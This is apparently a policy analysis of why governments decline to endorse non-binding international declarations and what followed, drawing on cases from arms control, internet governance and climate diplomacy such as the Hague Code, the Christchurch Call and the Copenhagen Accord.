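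The declaration did not lead to a treaty either. A working group at UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, recommended a binding ban on reproductive cloning in 2008, withdrew the recommendation in 2009 and revived it in 2010. The United States, Germany and Brazil preferred the status quo, and UNESCO dropped the idea in 2011. By 2015 a committee of member states had become more favourable to the idea, but Langlois found no practical progress.

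### The 2007 declaration on Indigenous peoples

The states that opposed the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which does not concern technology, behaved very differently afterwards. The General Assembly adopted it in September 2007 by 144 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, objecting mainly to its provisions on self-determination, rights to land and resources, and Indigenous peoples' consent to decisions that affect them. All four faced extensive Indigenous land claims, so following the declaration would have required more of them than of many states that voted yes.

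They also worried about its legal effect. The United States denied that the declaration was, or could become, customary law. New Zealand argued that a state could not responsibly endorse a text that purported to set out people's rights and then treat it as merely aspirational.

All four then reversed their positions and endorsed it, Australia in 2009 and the others in 2010, but each government insisted that the declaration was not legally binding. Canada added that it neither reflected customary law nor changed Canadian law. The United States said it had moral and political force but did not state current international law. By their own account, then, the four gave up no legal ground by endorsing it. Their reasons for doing so are less clear. Three of them had changed government since the vote, which may explain the reversals better than any cost of refusing, but Canada still had the same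 prime minister.

A declaration can acquire legal force without becoming custom, as later happened in Canada. A new government dropped the country's remaining objections in 2016, and in 2021 Parliament passed an act requiring the federal government to make Canadian law consistent with the declaration. Because this duty came from a domestic statute, a later parliament could repeal it.

### How much is legally at stake

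A refusal spares a state a duty under customary law only if several things happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a declaration has a 50% chance of being precise enough to contain a usable rule. If it does, there is a 30% chance that most states, including those with the technology, come to follow the rule. If they do, there is a 30% chance that they follow it because they believe the law requires it, and a 50% chance that the refuser is still objecting by then. The chance that the refusal protects the state is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 2%. The refusal adds even less protection than this, because signing with a clear explanation would often have given the same protection.

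More is at stake legally for a state that leads in a technology when the text is precise, has nearly universal support and is presented as a statement of existing law. Almost nothing is at stake legally when the text is a page of shared aims from a summit of a few dozen governments. A government that cites legal risk when refusing such a page is probably refusing for political reasons, or because it fears that its own officials, courts or legislature will treat the text as a commitment.

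## Case histories from weapons and space

Because the legal stakes are usually small, one has to study individual refusals to learn their motives and costs. A case history can establish the order of events and the reasons governments gave, but not what a state would have done if the text had never existed. For example, India agreed in 2005 to give Pakistan advance notice of missile tests, and in 2016 it joined a code that asks for such notices. An observer who didn't know about the 2005 agreement might credit the code with the practice.

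The best-documented refusals are also unrepresentative, because governments issue press releases when they change their minds but may never explain a decision to stay out.

### India, China and the Hague Code

The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation opened in November 2002. It asks states to exercise "maximum possible restraint" in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction, but each state can decide how much restraint is possible. The reporting duties are precise. According to Arms Control Today's *India Joins Ballistic Missile Initiatives* (2016), subscribers agree to announce launches in advance and declare their missile policies every year, and they also agree not to help other countries' missile programmes.

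India helped negotiate the Code but stayed out for more than 13 years, subscribing on 2 June 2016. On 27 June it became the 35th member of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal group of supplier states that coordinate limits on missile exports. India had long wanted to join. *India's Membership of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Nayan and Kolås, 2016) notes that the United States imposed sanctions under the regime in 1992 over India's trade in rocket engines with a Russian supplier. When India applied, it said that being outside the regime was hurting its space programme. However, these problems came from exclusion from the MTCR, and India would have faced them whether or not it subscribed to the Code.

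The timing suggests that India joined the Code because of the prospect of MTCR membership. Four days after it joined, a former chair of the MTCR tweeted that only "procedural formalities" remained before India's admission. An official familiar with the bid told Arms Control Today that one of India's "primary motivations" for joining such arrangements was to strengthen its application to the Nuclear Suppliers Group by presenting itself as a responsible state.

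It is less clear that subscribing won India its place. Italy had blocked the application in October 2015, which The Hindu linked to an unrelated dispute over India's prosecution of two Italian marines. India's Supreme Court let the second marine go home in late May 2016, a week before India joined the Code, so the main obstacle may have disappeared anyway. The Nuclear Suppliers Group still turned India down that June. India probably joined the Code to enter the export-control groups, but joining was at most a minor reason one of them admitted it.

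China's record shows that a state may want to join the MTCR and still not subscribe to the Code. China applied to the MTCR in 2004 and the members did not admit it, but it did not try to improve its chances by subscribing. According to The Wire, China, Pakistan, Israel and Iran were all still outside the Code in June 2016. China had still not subscribed by 2025. India had better prospects of admission to the MTCR. It had been aligning its export rules with the MTCR's since a joint statement with the United States in 2005, and President Obama publicly backed its application.

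India's subscription is a clear case of formal convergence, but there is little sign that it changed India's conduct. The export rules and the launch notices to Pakistan predate the subscription. India has also continued to develop long-range missiles, and in March 2024 it tested one designed to carry several warheads.

### Britain and the Safe Schools Declaration

Argentina and Norway led the drafting of the Safe Schools Declaration, which opened for endorsement in Oslo in May 2015. Johnson (2018), then the British foreign secretary, described it as an assurance that governments would take "all feasible measures to protect schools during armed conflict". Britain attended the consultations on the text but did not endorse it. Ministers said they supported the aim but objected to the content, arguing that the attached guidelines did not match the wording of the laws of war. They may also have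 feared constraint, since critics could have used the guidelines to hold British forces to a stricter standard than the law did.

Britain became the 74th state to endorse the Safe Schools Declaration in April 2018, without winning any change to the text. By then, two-thirds of Council of Europe members and three-quarters of European Union members had joined, according to GCPEA, a coalition that campaigns for the declaration (*United Kingdom 74th state to endorse the Safe Schools Declaration*, 2018). Pressure had also grown at home, where Unicef UK had been campaigning since February 2016 and counted 170,000 supporters, including business leaders and hundreds of schools.

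It is hard to tell which of these pressures mattered. The prime minister had changed in 2016, though the same party remained in power. The government also announced its decision while hosting a Commonwealth summit in London, where a popular humanitarian pledge was convenient. Staying out had, however, brought Britain criticism at home and growing distance from its usual partners.

Britain set up a working group of policy and legal experts from across government to carry out the declaration, according to its own account in the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent's *Report on pledge*. Many endorsers do less, but the account covers only administrative work and does not describe how soldiers treat schools.

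When Britain refused to sign the declaration on protecting schools from attack in 2015, it objected to particular wording, offered no rival text and kept attending meetings. These actions were a better guide to what it would do next than the refusal itself, which did not mean that Britain was indifferent to such attacks.

### The exporters outside the drone declaration

In October 2016 the US State Department published a joint declaration on the export and use of armed drones. It affirmed that the laws of war and human rights law apply to drones and called for transparency about exports. About 45 states joined at the start, and 53 had joined by 2017. The department intended the declaration's broad principles to lead to more detailed standards, and it took a similar approach to military AI in 2023.

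Many of the states most important to the armed drone trade were missing from the declaration on exports. AINonline's *U.S., Other Nations Sign Declaration on Armed Drone Exports* (2016) named Israel, Russia, China and India among the absent producers. Jensen (2016), in *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade*, added two important buyers, France and the United Arab Emirates. It is unclear which of these states the United States had invited, so some may not have refused to sign.

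Commercial interest could explain why exporters stayed out, but it is a weak explanation for France, which was buying its drones from the United States. Hostility to the host is not a plausible motive for France or Israel either. But staying out had such minor consequences that even a mild dislike of the text would have been reason enough.

Absentees mainly stood to lose influence over the detailed standards, but the signatories appear never to have agreed on any. China went on selling armed drones to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. An article in Lawfare had argued that an agreement would have little effect on the spread of drones unless the United States got every major exporter and operator to join. In 2017, Amnesty International and other campaigners asked for commitments instead of mere principles, and for a process to review whether states kept them.

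The exporters that did not sign may even have influenced the declaration's sponsor, the United States. In July 2020 the Trump administration relaxed its restrictions on exporting large drones, and its officials cited Chinese sales as a reason. When signatories compete with outsiders for the same customers, a state's refusal to sign can mean that signatories lose more sales by limiting their own exports. This is much less of a problem for a pledge to protect schools, which is only slightly harder for a state to keep when others break it.

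### Anti-satellite missile tests

A direct-ascent anti-satellite missile flies straight at its target without first going into orbit. In November 2021 Russia used one to destroy one of its own old satellites, creating more than 1,800 pieces of trackable debris. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of such missiles and encouraged other states to do the same. There is no common document to sign, so a state joins by announcing its own pledge. Eight states had done so by November 2022. By January 2025 the number was 37, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, a briefing that urged the US government to keep the policy.

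The pledge required little of the United States. The country had destroyed one satellite with an air-launched missile in 1985 and another with a missile-defence interceptor in 2008, but the Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that the US had not stated any intention since the Cold War to field a dedicated weapon of this type. The pledge allows states to develop such missiles and even use them in war. The US Defense Department strongly supported the pledge because debris threatens the satellites that American forces depend on.

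The United States then took the idea to the UN. The General Assembly's *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), a non-binding resolution, calls on all states to commit not to conduct these tests. It passed in December by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it, and India, the only other country to have carried out such a test, abstained.

About three-quarters of the states that voted for the resolution had still not made the pledge two years later. Few could have been planning a test, since most countries lack the technology, so they had little to gain from a separate announcement. As in this case, a missing signature often indicates indifference.

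The vote may also show a state following an ally. The Central African Republic, whose government relied on Russian military contractors, supported the resolution in committee on 1 November but voted against it five weeks later. No change in the text explains the switch, though the country may have had other reasons.

#### The reasons that opponents gave

China objected mainly that the pledge would preserve an American advantage. In South China Morning Post's *China’s military blasts US call to ban anti-satellite missile tests*, the Chinese military newspaper PLA Daily argued that the United States had already tested enough to need no more. In August 2023 the foreign ministry added that the pledge placed no substantial limit on American forces in space. Both points are partly right. The pledge constrained the United States little, because it has other ways to disable satellites. But China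 had also destroyed a satellite in 2007, and Russia had done so only months before the pledge, so both had already demonstrated the capability when the United States called for an end to testing.

Other governments said they wanted a stronger text. According to the minutes of the UN General Assembly First Committee's *28th meeting* (2022), Cuba complained that the commitment had no legal force, covered only tests that create debris and did not forbid the use of force in space. Sri Lanka abstained because the draft did not address the research, production and use of the missiles. India wanted a verifiable treaty on all threats in space, and thought debris should be handled under the existing convention on liability for damage.

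Russia did not explain its vote on the American draft at that meeting. The Russian delegate, speaking about a related British proposal, said that only a comprehensive and binding treaty could prevent an arms race, and accused Western states of writing rules to suit themselves.

The objection that a ban on one kind of anti-satellite test is too narrow is more convincing from some of these governments than from others. Sri Lanka had no anti-satellite missiles and had co-sponsored other resolutions on weapons in space, so its desire for broader rules is easy to believe. Russia proposed rival texts, but one of them, on further measures against an arms race in space, did not mention anti-satellite tests, as Switzerland pointed out when it abstained. The ban's narrowness was therefore probably not Russia's main objection.

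The United States and its allies were just as unwilling to support Russia's texts. A Russian resolution against being the first to place weapons in space passed by 123 votes to 50, with the United States voting against. At least 84 states must have voted for both this resolution and the American one, so much of the UN saw no conflict between them. Russia and the United States therefore seem to have opposed each other's texts in good part because of their rivalry, and because each text would have restricted its sponsor least.

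#### What followed

Refusing did not shut Russia or China out of anything important. Discussion of space weapons continued in UN working groups open to all members. In April 2025 Russia reportedly held up one of these groups with procedural objections (Raju 2026, *Space security governance*).

No destructive anti-satellite test of this kind is publicly known to have taken place between the US pledge and January 2025. That is almost no evidence that the pledge worked, or that Russia and China were following it in practice, because such tests were already rare. *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (Arms Control Today, 2022) cites a count of 16 destructive anti-satellite tests since 1968, or about 0.3 a year. If tests occurred at random at that rate, one would expect about 0.8 in those two and three-quarter years, and the chance of none would be e^(−0.8), or about 45%.

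Positions have since hardened. In 2025 the United States began work on Golden Dome, a missile-defence system meant to include interceptors in orbit. That autumn, only the United States and Israel voted against the UN's annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space. The United States objected to the resolution's mention of a draft treaty by China and Russia. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*, China's ambassador for disarmament, Shen (2025), cited Golden Dome as a threat to lasting peace in space. China had earlier complained that the test pledge left the United States free to build other space weapons, and Golden Dome has made that complaint look stronger than it did in 2022.

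### The landmine treaty as a comparator

None of these four cases provides a long record of how a state behaved after refusing to sign. The 1997 Ottawa treaty on antipersonnel landmines does, but it is binding, so it can only serve as a comparison. It bans members from using, producing, stockpiling or transferring the mines. By 2024 it had 164 members, but the United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan had not joined. The United States objected mainly that it needed mines to defend South Korea.

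Bower, in *Norms Without the Great Powers*, argues that the treaty banning antipersonnel mines created a social standard strong enough to change the conduct of states that never joined, including the United States. Bower and a co-author reported in a 2021 Just Security article that US forces had not used these mines since 1991, apart from one incident in Afghanistan in 2002. The United States had not exported any since 1992 and had bought no new ones for more than two decades. It had also removed all mines that stay active indefinitely from its operational stocks and spent more than $2 billion on finding alternatives.

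The treaty can't have started this restraint, because the last large-scale use and the end of exports both came several years before it. The earlier campaign against mines might have had some influence, but so might a lack of wars in which American commanders wanted mines. Weapons design provides better evidence of the treaty's influence. Until 2020, every new system under development required a soldier to set it off, which the treaty allowed. A government that was merely losing interest in mines would have had no reason to design weapons to fit a treaty it had rejected.

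Bower's finding does not hold for every non-member. E-International Relations' *Review* of Bower's book notes that some non-members adapted only partly and tried to preserve conditions under which they could still use mines. India said at the UN in 2022 that it favoured the eventual elimination of antipersonnel mines but wanted effective alternatives first. Another great power that refused the treaty largely stopped using mines, but Russia, which also refused it, has laid them on an enormous scale. Marla Keenan of CNA, an American research organisation, wrote in 2024 that nearly a third of Ukraine may contain landmines, almost all of them Russian.

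American policy on the mines, unlike American use of them, has changed repeatedly.

| Year | Administration | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–1997 | Clinton | Called for the eventual elimination of antipersonnel mines, then declined to join the treaty |
| 2004 | George W. Bush | Rejected a complete ban but began phasing out mines that stay active indefinitely |
| 2014 | Obama | Ruled out use beyond the Korean Peninsula and promised to look for a way to join |
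| 2020 | Trump | Allowed self-deactivating mines anywhere, with a regional commander's approval |
| 2022 | Biden | Restored the limits outside the Korean Peninsula |
| 2025 | Trump | Rescinded the Biden limits |

US practice on mines did not always match US policy. Bower and a co-author found no sign that US forces had used mines in the first year and a half after the 2020 policy change, or that the Pentagon had bought new ones. The Biden administration had a policy close to the treaty but agreed in November 2024 to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which ended three decades without transfers.

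### Whether convergence in substance is easier to undo

Keenan argues that a treaty is harder to abandon than a policy, because a new administration can replace a policy at any time. In 2020 a three-page memo from the US defence secretary was enough to replace the country's landmine policy. A state leaving the Ottawa treaty must give six months' notice, and if it is in an armed conflict when the notice expires, it remains bound until the conflict ends.

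This protection was tested in 2025, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. Their parliaments had to approve the decision first, and the withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine could not leave while at war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. Membership slowed these governments and forced them to justify themselves in public, but it did not stop them once they thought they needed mines.

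Still, no member had left the mine ban treaty before 2025, while American policy reversed direction three times between 2020 and 2025. This difference is partly a selection effect, because most members had no use for mines and so no reason to leave, whereas the United States had stayed out because its armed forces wanted to keep the option of using them. A fairer comparison is between the United States and the five states on Russia's border, which all had some military reason to want mines. There the treaty seems to have made reversal slower and more visible, though five withdrawals in a single year are limited evidence for a general rule.

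A refuser's restraint probably lasts longest when resuming the old conduct would take time and money. By 2020 the United States had no production line for antipersonnel mines, and its remaining stocks were becoming useless as their batteries ran down, so a new policy could not immediately restore the old capability. A pause in anti-satellite tests is easier to reverse, because Russia and China have kept their missiles and either could end the pause with a single launch.

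Joining a non-binding declaration provides much less assurance than joining a treaty. A state that has endorsed the Safe Schools Declaration or pledged not to test anti-satellite missiles can withdraw by announcement, without advance notice or a vote in parliament. It would face some embarrassment, which a state that had merely adopted the same conduct would largely avoid. Otherwise the two are about equally free to change course, so what each has dismantled is a better guide to whether its restraint will last.

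## Case histories from internet governance

Private companies run most of the internet, and many of the largest are American. Some internet declarations can therefore work without the US government, provided that American companies cooperate. Weapons declarations are different, because a government that refuses to sign one usually controls the weapons.

### The Paris Call on cyberspace

President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace on 12 November 2018. (The 2026 Paris Call on AI is a different text.) The French Foreign Ministry's published version affirms that international law applies online and lists nine aims, such as protecting elections from hacking and discouraging companies from "hacking back" at attackers. The only follow-up supporters agreed to was meeting again at two conferences in 2019.

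More than 50 states joined the Paris Call within days, but the United States, Australia and Israel did not. The Washington Examiner's *‘Hot air’ from Paris won’t power the future of cybersecurity* reports that the State Department at first gave no reason. The department later said it supported the Call's objectives but had "reservations with certain elements of the text", which it did not name. It added that its own cyber strategy promoted principles consistent with the Call.

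Outsiders had to guess why the United States did not sign the Paris Call. VICE News' *The US joined with Russia, China and North Korea* quoted a former White House official who blamed the administration's general approach to foreign policy, and noted that the government had just given its agencies more freedom to launch cyberattacks. A wish to keep that freedom is a weak explanation, because the Call condemns peacetime attacks that cause significant or indiscriminate harm but does not ask states to give up offensive operations. Britain had publicly acknowledged such operations earlier that year, and it was on the French Foreign Ministry's *Liste des soutiens à l'Appel de Paris* (2018) on launch day.

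The refusal caused some embarrassment, since headlines grouped the United States with its adversaries while the US Chamber of Commerce and many American companies backed the Call. Other costs are hard to find. The United States kept promoting much the same principles at the UN, where it sponsored a new expert group on cyber norms in December 2018. In September 2019 it led 27 states in a joint statement on responsible behaviour in cyberspace.

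Signatories of the Paris Call told Axios in *U.S. hasn't signed cyber principles — yet* (2018) that the United States had not ruled out joining, and it joined in November 2021 with the text unchanged. Price (2021), in *The United States Supports the Paris Call*, announced for the State Department that joining "does not mark a change in U.S. Government policy" and that the United States would interpret the Call's broad language consistently with its existing obligations. The Trump administration could have attached the same explanation in 2018, so its unspecified reservations were probably not the main obstacle.

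By 2021 the United States had a new president who had promised to work more closely with other countries. It also needed to repair relations with France after Australia cancelled a French submarine contract in favour of a deal with the United States and Britain. Two months after the cancellation, while Vice President Kamala Harris was visiting Paris, the State Department announced that the United States was joining. This was an easy courtesy to the host, and the new administration could offer it only because the previous one had refused to join.

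### The Christchurch Call on terrorist content

In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the attack on Facebook. Two months later France's president, Emmanuel Macron, and New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, launched the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments for governments and internet companies on terrorist and violent extremist content. Seventeen countries adopted it at the start, as did Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter, according to the French Embassy in Brunei's *The Christchurch Call to Action*. McCulloch reported in *Christchurch Call* that the number of countries had risen to 48 by that September.

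The United States again refused to sign while supporting the Christchurch Call's "overall goals" (CNN, *Trump administration declines to join Christchurch Call to Action*, 2019). This time it gave a reason, with the White House science office arguing that "the best tool to defeat terrorist speech is productive speech" (The Hill, *White House won’t endorse global call to fight online extremism*). Officials also mentioned constitutional concerns.

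The constitutional objection to the Christchurch Call does not fit its text well. Just Security's *Christchurch Calls and Washington Isn't Answering* pointed out that the Call only asks governments to "consider appropriate action" against the spread of terrorist and violent extremist content. The text, published by the French Foreign Ministry as *The Christchurch Call to Action*, also limits enforcement to "applicable laws" and repeatedly protects freedom of expression. Nothing in it would have required a law that the First Amendment forbids.

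A political objection is more plausible. The companies promised "immediate and permanent removal" of terrorist content, and many of the president's supporters already thought social media companies removed too much conservative speech. On the day it refused to sign, the White House opened an online form where people could report political censorship by those companies.

The platforms made the Call's most specific commitments, so it could affect what Americans saw online without the US government's signature. Refusing to sign also did not shut the government out of later work. The companies turned their joint counter-terrorism forum into an independent organisation, and in 2020 the United States took a seat on its advisory committee.

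The Biden administration joined the Christchurch Call in May 2021. *Statement by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021) said that the United States would take no steps that violated the First Amendment. Four months after a mob attacked the US Capitol, the State Department called domestic violent extremism "a compelling priority" in a statement that HSToday reported. New Zealand described the decision as "a formalisation" of an existing relationship, according to Scoop's *PM Spokesperson Comment On US Joining The Christchurch Call*.

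In both cases a new president endorsed an existing text and explained how he would interpret it. There is little sign that staying out had harmed the United States enough to force either decision. In 2019, election polls would have been a better guide than the wording of the two Calls to whether the United States would join.

### Whether American support has lasted

The United States does not appear to have renounced either Call, but it has left several bodies that do related work. In January 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 organisations (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). They include the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that defends human rights online; the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which the United States had helped to set up; and the Global Counterterrorism Forum,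 whose work is praised in the Christchurch text. Neither Call is on the list, but that is weak evidence of support, because the order dealt with organisations and treaties and Trump's review was still under way.

American support for the principles on cyberspace seems to have survived. Pawlak and Painter (2026), in *Resetting Cyber Relations with the United States*, found that the government still accepted that international law applies online and still backed voluntary norms, even as it withdrew from institutions. They call this "institutional continuity without institutional leadership". In 2018 the United States did nearly the reverse when it rejected a declaration but invested in the institutions. Its partners have probably lost more this time, because the loss of American money and staff hurts them much more than the lack of a signature.

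US support for the Christchurch Call seems to have weakened. *The New US Counter-Terrorism Strategy* (Holmer, 2026) notes that the strategy of May 2026 omits racially and ethnically motivated extremism, the threat the State Department stressed when the United States joined the Call. The Call may also matter less to everyone. Its chief executive wrote in *Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety* (Ash, 2026) that some online safety forums had struggled to sustain participation as attention and money moved to AI.

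### India and the Osaka declaration

Japan used its presidency of the G20 to launch the Osaka Declaration on Digital Economy in June 2019. The declaration backed negotiations on electronic commerce among some members of the World Trade Organization. Japan wanted the resulting rules to let data cross borders freely, with safeguards such as privacy protection, an idea it called "data free flow with trust". The United States, China, Russia and the European Union signed, but India, Indonesia and South Africa refused.

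India refused to start negotiations because it objected to both the forum and the constraint. It argued that the whole WTO membership should discuss any rules on data. Its officials also regarded data as a source of national wealth, and the government was still drafting a privacy law that would have made companies keep copies of personal data in India. India did accept the summit's main communiqué, which used the phrase "data free flow with trust" favourably, so the phrase itself was not the obstacle.

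Its later positions in trade talks were consistent with that:

- In 2020 its commerce minister told G20 colleagues that developing countries needed room to finish their own laws before they could accept data free flow with trust.
- In 2021 India and South Africa argued that groups of WTO members could not add new rules to the organisation's system without everyone's consent.
- In 2022 India joined three parts of the US-led Indo-Pacific Economic Framework but stayed out of the part on trade, which was to include digital rules.
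- Also in 2022, it signed a trade agreement with the United Arab Emirates whose digital chapter had only weak wording on data flows and no procedure for settling disputes.
- In 2025 it signed an agreement with Britain that did not guarantee free data flows, although India did accept limits on demanding companies' source code.

India's refusal accurately signalled its position but added little to what other governments knew. India had stayed out when a group of WTO members began preparing the e-commerce talks in 2017, and again when they agreed to negotiate in January 2019.

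The refusal was a poorer guide to what India would do at home, and anyone who took it as a promise of strict data localisation would have been partly wrong. India dropped its draft privacy law in 2022, and the act that replaced it in 2023 allows companies to send personal data abroad unless the government restricts transfers to a particular country. Separate rules still keep payment data in India. The government seems to have wanted the freedom to restrict data more than the restrictions themselves.

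Of the states that refused to sign, Indonesia later took part in the WTO talks, while India and South Africa did not. The United States, which had signed in Osaka, withdrew its support for binding rules on data flows in October 2023 because it wanted room to regulate its own technology companies. This brought a leading signatory closer to India's position on data flows, though not because of anything India did. The text that the negotiators published in 2024 did not guarantee free data flows.

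### Democracies outside the Declaration for the Future of the Internet

In April 2022 the United States and about 60 partners launched the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, which was meant to contrast an open internet with the controlled networks of states such as Russia and China. India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa did not join. A US official said at the launch that there was still time for India to join, so India had probably refused. It is less clear how hard the United States had tried to recruit the others. South Korea did not join at the launch either, but within a month it announced it was ready to endorse the text, which suggests a delay more than an objection.

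The declaration asks governments not to shut down the internet, wholly or in part. Complying would have required a big change in India, where state governments often cut mobile service during protests and even school examinations. The campaign group Access Now counted 84 shutdowns there in 2022, more than in any other country. The declaration also endorses "data free flow with trust", which India had resisted in trade talks. India said little publicly about why it didn't sign, but either clause could explain its refusal.

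India suffered no visible consequences for refusing. In May 2022, less than a month after the launch, President Biden and Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced a new partnership on critical and emerging technologies. The missing signature did not matter much because India was so useful to the United States as a counterweight to China.

India's refusal was arguably more candid than some of the endorsements, because other governments could infer from it that India did not intend to stop shutting down internet access. Senegal joined the declaration, then cut mobile internet access during unrest in June 2023 and again in February 2024.

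In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text that also calls on states to refrain from internet shutdowns. India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa let it pass by consensus. They may have disliked the American-led forum more than the clause. But objecting alone at the UN is also more conspicuous than not signing a declaration, and a government can join a consensus without intending to comply. India continued to impose shutdowns, and Access Now counted 84 there in 2024.

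### The 2012 Dubai conference as a comparator

The International Telecommunication Regulations are a binding treaty from 1988 on how countries connect their telephone and data networks. In December 2012 the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency responsible for the treaty, held a conference in Dubai to revise it. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted the union to have a larger role in governing the internet, while the United States and its allies wanted to leave that to the existing mix of companies, engineers, campaigners and governments.

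The conference produced a compromise treaty that left out the most ambitious proposals. It still had articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages, which critics feared governments would use to justify censorship. Delegates also attached a resolution inviting states to discuss internet policy within the union. The American delegation cited this resolution among its reasons for refusing the whole treaty, even though it was non-binding.

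Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did so at the conference, including Russia, China, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and South Korea. The 55 that did not sign included the United States, Japan, India, Australia and nearly all of Europe.

The revised treaty came into force in 2015 between the states that had accepted it, while the 1988 version still governed their dealings with the others. The states that refused were home to a large share of the world's internet companies and long-distance networks. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the root servers, the top of the internet's address system, were American. The signatories could discuss internet policy at the union, but they could not make these organisations follow the results.

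The refusals were only one reason the treaty had little effect. Its internet provisions were vague, and by 2012 private contracts already governed most of the traffic between networks, so the treaty might not have changed much even if every state had accepted it.

### Isolating the refuser or disabling the text

Refusing to sign isolates a state when the others can carry on without it, but makes the text ineffective when they need something that state controls. The number of signatures is not enough to tell which has happened, as in Dubai, where 62% of the delegations signed.

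| Text | Main states outside | What the text depended on | Effect of their absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | United States, until 2021 | Public support for shared principles | Embarrassed the US government, but American companies joined anyway |
| Christchurch Call | United States, until 2021 | Platforms removing content | Left the US government isolated, while the platforms acted without it |
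| Osaka declaration | India, Indonesia, South Africa | Enough states willing to negotiate | Did not stop the talks |
| Declaration for the Future of the Internet | India, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa | Each government's restraint at home | Left the country with the most shutdowns uncovered |
| Dubai treaty | United States, Japan, most of Europe | Cooperation between networks | Left the old rules in force for much of the world's traffic |

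How much a refusal weakens a declaration depends partly on whether a rule can work in one country alone or needs both countries to have signed. As a hypothetical example, suppose the signatories have 30% of the world's network connections and international traffic runs between connections at random. A promise not to shut down the internet works in each country separately, so it covers 30% of connections. A rule about traffic between two networks applies only where both are in signatory states, so it covers 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the traffic.

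A refusing state that cannot stop a negotiation may still be able to limit its result. India could not prevent the WTO's e-commerce talks, but it can veto adding their outcome to the organisation's rulebook, because that requires consensus. In 2024 it used the same kind of veto to block a separate agreement on investment that more than 120 members supported.

A government's power to make an agreement ineffective by refusing to sign it also depends on whether its companies follow its lead. American firms largely shared their government's opposition to the Dubai treaty, but not its objections to the Christchurch Call. Their signatures mattered more to the Call than Washington's refusal to sign.

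## Case histories from climate diplomacy

In 2010, the United States withheld climate aid from Bolivia and Ecuador because they had not supported the non-binding Copenhagen Accord on climate change. The governments that refused declarations on weapons and the internet suffered no obvious retaliation.

### How states joined the Copenhagen Accord

President Obama and a small group of other leaders negotiated the Copenhagen Accord at the end of the UN climate conference in December 2009. It set a goal of limiting warming to 2°C and invited countries to register their own plans for cutting emissions. It also offered developing countries climate aid of $10 billion a year from 2010 to 2012, rising to $100 billion a year from 2020.

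Most negotiating groups wanted the conference to adopt the Accord, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009), but some developing countries objected to a process they called "undemocratic". The conference decides by consensus, so delegates settled overnight on weaker wording. The whole decision, published in UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009), is one sentence in which the conference "takes note" of the Accord, a phrase that acknowledges a text's existence without approving it.

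States then had to join one by one. On 18 January 2010 the UN climate secretariat invited those that wished to be associated with the Accord to write to it by the end of the month (IISD 2010). The notice mentioned the Accord's "legal character", which confused some governments. The Hindu's *Copenhagen Accord not legally binding* reports that the secretariat received questions about whether governments could physically sign it. A week later the secretariat explained that the Accord had no legal standing in the UN process, even for states that associated themselves with it, and that a letter was enough (IISD 2010). The secretariat eventually counted 141 supporters (UNFCCC, *Information provided by Parties to the Convention relating to the Copenhagen Accord*).

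Because states had to write letters, they could choose between degrees of support. Inside Climate News' *Nearly 100 Countries Formally ‘Associate’ with Copenhagen Accord* counted 13 countries, including China and India, that at first expressed support without associating themselves. Ecuador explicitly refused, writing that it "will not join".

### The aid cuts

In April 2010 Eilperin reported in The Washington Post that the State Department had decided to deny climate aid of $3 million to Bolivia and $2.5 million to Ecuador. The department had requested the money for that fiscal year, but Congress cut the wider programme from $373 million to $305.7 million. The cut meant that some countries would lose funding anyway, which may have made it easier to deny aid to two critics.

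Todd Stern, the US climate envoy, justified the policy by saying that the funding was part of the Accord, so "as a general matter" it would go to countries that had shown an interest in joining. He added that the policy was "not categorical". On this account, the United States was keeping the benefits of a deal for those who accepted it, not punishing anyone. But Doyle and Wynn pointed out in a Reuters report that the Accord did not reserve aid for its supporters.

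A leaked American cable also suggests a broader aim. *Cancun, Climate Change and WikiLeaks* (Goodman and Moynihan, 2010) reports that in February 2010 Michael Froman, a White House adviser, agreed on the need to "neutralize, co-opt or marginalize" unhelpful countries, including Bolivia and Ecuador. Both governments were already on poor terms with Washington, so the Accord may not have been the only reason for the cuts.

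Neither government changed its position. Bolivia's ambassador to the UN, Pablo Solón, called the cut in US climate aid "blackmail", and Council of Canadians' *Pablo Solon criticizes cut in U.S. climate aid to Bolivia* quotes an Associated Press report that Bolivia would not change its climate policies. Ecuador's ambassador called the decision "extortion" and offered the United States $2.5 million to sign the Kyoto Protocol, the binding climate treaty of 1997 (woborders.blog's *Dignidad y dinero*). In December, President Rafael Correa doubled the offer (Democracy Now!'s *Ecuadoran President Rafael Correa on WikiLeaks, the September Coup*, 2010). The United States had already signed the protocol in 1998 but never ratified it.

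Neither country appears among the Accord's supporters. That December, the UN conference in Cancún adopted much of the Accord's content as a formal decision. Only Bolivia objected, while Ecuador let the decision pass. The loss of aid probably doesn't explain Ecuador's choice, because its president was still mocking the penalty that week. Ecuador had also complained that a few countries wrote the Accord without consulting the rest, and the Cancún text was negotiated more openly.

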